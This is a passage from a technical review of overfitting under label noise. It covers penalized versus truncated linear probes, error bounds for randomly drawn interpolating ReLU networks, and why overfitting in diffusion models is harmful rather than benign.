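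This matches the σ²k/n rule, which applies when there are fewer components than samples. For least squares with 5,000 samples, the variance term is about 0.012σ² with 60 components, 0.11σ² with 512 and 0.34σ² with 1,280. EfficientNet-B0, which has the most features, also lost the most accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the probes minimized a logistic loss with a penalty on the weights and may not have fitted every label.

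The low-variance components do harm here because 512 or 1,280 features are too few to form a harmless tail for 5,000 images.

A stronger penalty worked better than cutting off the tail. The last column shows probes that used all components and a stronger penalty, chosen with 1,000 correctly labelled images. In every noisy setting tested, these probes beat the truncated probes that Wang and Zhang selected with the same images. A penalty shrinks the small components most, so it suppresses the noise without discarding the little signal they contain.

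The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100. At 20% noise, using all components was still best. Truncation gained 1.7 points at 40% noise and 4.6 points at 80%, where accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.0%. When Wang and Zhang also trained part of the network on the noisy labels, truncating the resulting features no longer helped. They ran this test only once, so it is unclear how far the fixed-feature result applies to networks whose features are still being trained.

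### Interpolating networks drawn at random

In every experiment above, an optimizer chose the network. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove the optimizer to isolate the effect of the architecture. They take a ReLU network with D layers of W units and draw its weights at random from all settings between −M and M that fit the training labels to within a small tolerance. This procedure can't be carried out in practice, but it can be studied mathematically.

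Suppose that a much smaller network, only w units wide, represents the true function, and that m of the n training labels are wrong. The proof compares the volumes of two sets of weights:

1. Take any weight setting whose predictions are wrong on at least a fraction t of new inputs. The chance that it fits the n − m correct labels is at most (1 − t)^(n−m), so very few bad networks survive a large sample.
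2. Now take a small network, u units wide, that fits all the training labels. It can be embedded in the large one by letting u units in each layer copy it and switching the others off. The outgoing weights of a switched-off unit can then take any value, which leaves only about uW of the W² weights in each layer constrained. Good networks therefore occupy a relatively large volume.
3. The bad networks become negligible once tn is larger than about uWD.

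To fit the wrong labels, the small network needs extra units. Madhow and Wang construct narrow spikes, one for each wrong label, and spread them over the D layers, which makes u about w + m/D. The error of the random network is then, with high probability, at most of order

W(wD + m)/n,

up to logarithms and a factor for the depth of the small network. If the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than n, the bound tends to zero for a network of fixed size. If a constant share f is wrong and the depth grows with n, it levels off at order Wf, which Madhow and Wang compare to tempered overfitting.

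This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that random interpolating networks have an error floor. It is also weak, because the error is a probability and a bound of order Wf is informative only if f is well below 1/W, which is 1% for a network 100 units wide. For a fixed noise level, the bound grows with the logarithm of n and eventually becomes uninformative. The result does show that spikes around wrong labels need not make the function worse elsewhere, even when the selection does not favour simple solutions.

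### Why diffusion models differ

Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of the noise that a network predicts. Each training input y = ax + bξ mixes an image x, which has d pixel values, with Gaussian noise ξ, where b is the noise level and a² + b² = 1. The network learns to predict ξ from y by minimizing squared error.

The task looks like ordinary regression with noisy labels, and one might expect the same harmless overfitting. The difference is that training draws fresh noise each time it uses an image, so the network never has a fixed list of labels to memorize. Averaged over all possible noise, the training objective has a single best solution. Given y, it estimates the clean image as

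Σ_j w_j x_j, with w_j proportional to exp(−‖y − ax_j‖²/(2b²)),

where the x_j are the training images and the weights add up to 1. When b is small, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest training image. Generating images with this predictor reproduces the training set.

A regression model can fit a wrong label with a narrow spike that new inputs almost never hit. A diffusion model has no such freedom, because the noisy copies of each image fill a whole region and the objective determines the right output everywhere in it. Write f̂ for the predictor that is best on the training images and f* for the one that is best on the whole distribution. For any network g,

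‖g − f̂‖² + ‖g − f*‖² ≥ ½‖f̂ − f*‖².

So g can be close to both only if they are close to each other, which requires the training images to cover the distribution densely.

Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, make this precise for any network architecture. Let b₀ be the smallest noise level used in training and d′ the intrinsic dimension of the data, meaning the number of directions in which images really vary. For small enough b₀, the training and test losses can both be small only if

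n ≥ (8b₀√d)^(−d′/2).

For images with 3,072 values and b₀ = 0.0005, this is 3.5 million images if d′ = 20 and about 12 trillion if d′ = 40. If training goes down to b₀ = 0, no number of images is enough under common weightings of the noise levels.

The bound's explicit constants are loose. Farghly and colleagues mention common cutoffs that correspond to noise levels between about 0.004 and 0.04. With 3,072 values per image, 8b₀√d is then above 1, and the bound requires less than one image. For practical settings, the argument therefore depends more on the structure of the objective and on experiments than on this formula.

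Their linear example shows where the error arises. The images have d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, and there are fewer than d training images. The training images have no variance in the directions they do not span, so whatever y contains there must be noise. A fully trained network treats everything in those directions as noise, which gives perfect predictions there on its training images. A new image does vary in those directions, and the network removes that part of it too. At b = 0.1, the squared error in the recovered image is 1 in each such direction, while the best predictor, which nearly copies y, has an error of 0.01.

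Unlike regression with more parameters than samples, this example has only one solution, so the solution does not depend on the optimizer. Another difference is that the error comes from having too few images, not from label noise, which training averages away.

*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) connects the two cases by fixing the number of noisy copies of each image, m. With m = 1, the task is ordinary regression. In a two-layer model with random first-layer weights, the test loss peaks as the network grows large enough to interpolate, then falls below its earlier minimum. With m = 2, overfitting is already visibly harmful. As m grows, the peak moves to larger networks and disappears in the limit, leaving the U-shaped curve that Farghly and colleagues found.

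Urfin and colleagues checked this on U-Nets, the standard architecture for diffusion models. They trained networks of about 29,000 to 240 million parameters for two million steps on small greyscale photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. With 2,048 images and 8 noisy copies of each, the test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again as the networks grew, but it settled above its first minimum. It settled higher at lower noise levels. The peak came roughly where the number of parameters equals the number of values to fit, here 2,048 images × 8 copies × 1,024 pixels, or about 17 million. Standard training uses around 2,000 noisy copies per image, which would put the peak at about 4 billion parameters if the same rule held, but they do not expect it to hold in general.

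Past the peak, the variance component of the test loss falls in both regression and the diffusion models. In the diffusion models, though, the bias is larger than before the peak and stays large, because bigger networks come closer to the memorizing predictor. The tendency toward simple solutions that helps in regression is still present, but it leads toward the wrong function.

Large networks are still worth using if training stops early enough. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each U-Net at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and the loss fell steadily with network size. A large network stopped early outperformed every smaller one trained to the end. A measure of how closely the generated images resemble real ones still had a peak, and Urfin and colleagues attribute this to test loss not fully reflecting image quality.

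Using one network for all noise levels also helps. Farghly and colleagues prove that in the linear model, a network that must use the same output rule at every noise level behaves at low noise as if it had a ridge penalty. When a U-Net was trained on a range of noise levels, widening the range raised its training error at the lowest level, while its test error there first fell and then rose.

Earlier studies cited by Urfin and colleagues found that the training time a diffusion model needs to produce good images does not grow with the number of training images, n, while the time until it starts to reproduce individual training images grows in proportion to n. A larger training set therefore leaves more time to stop training between these two points.
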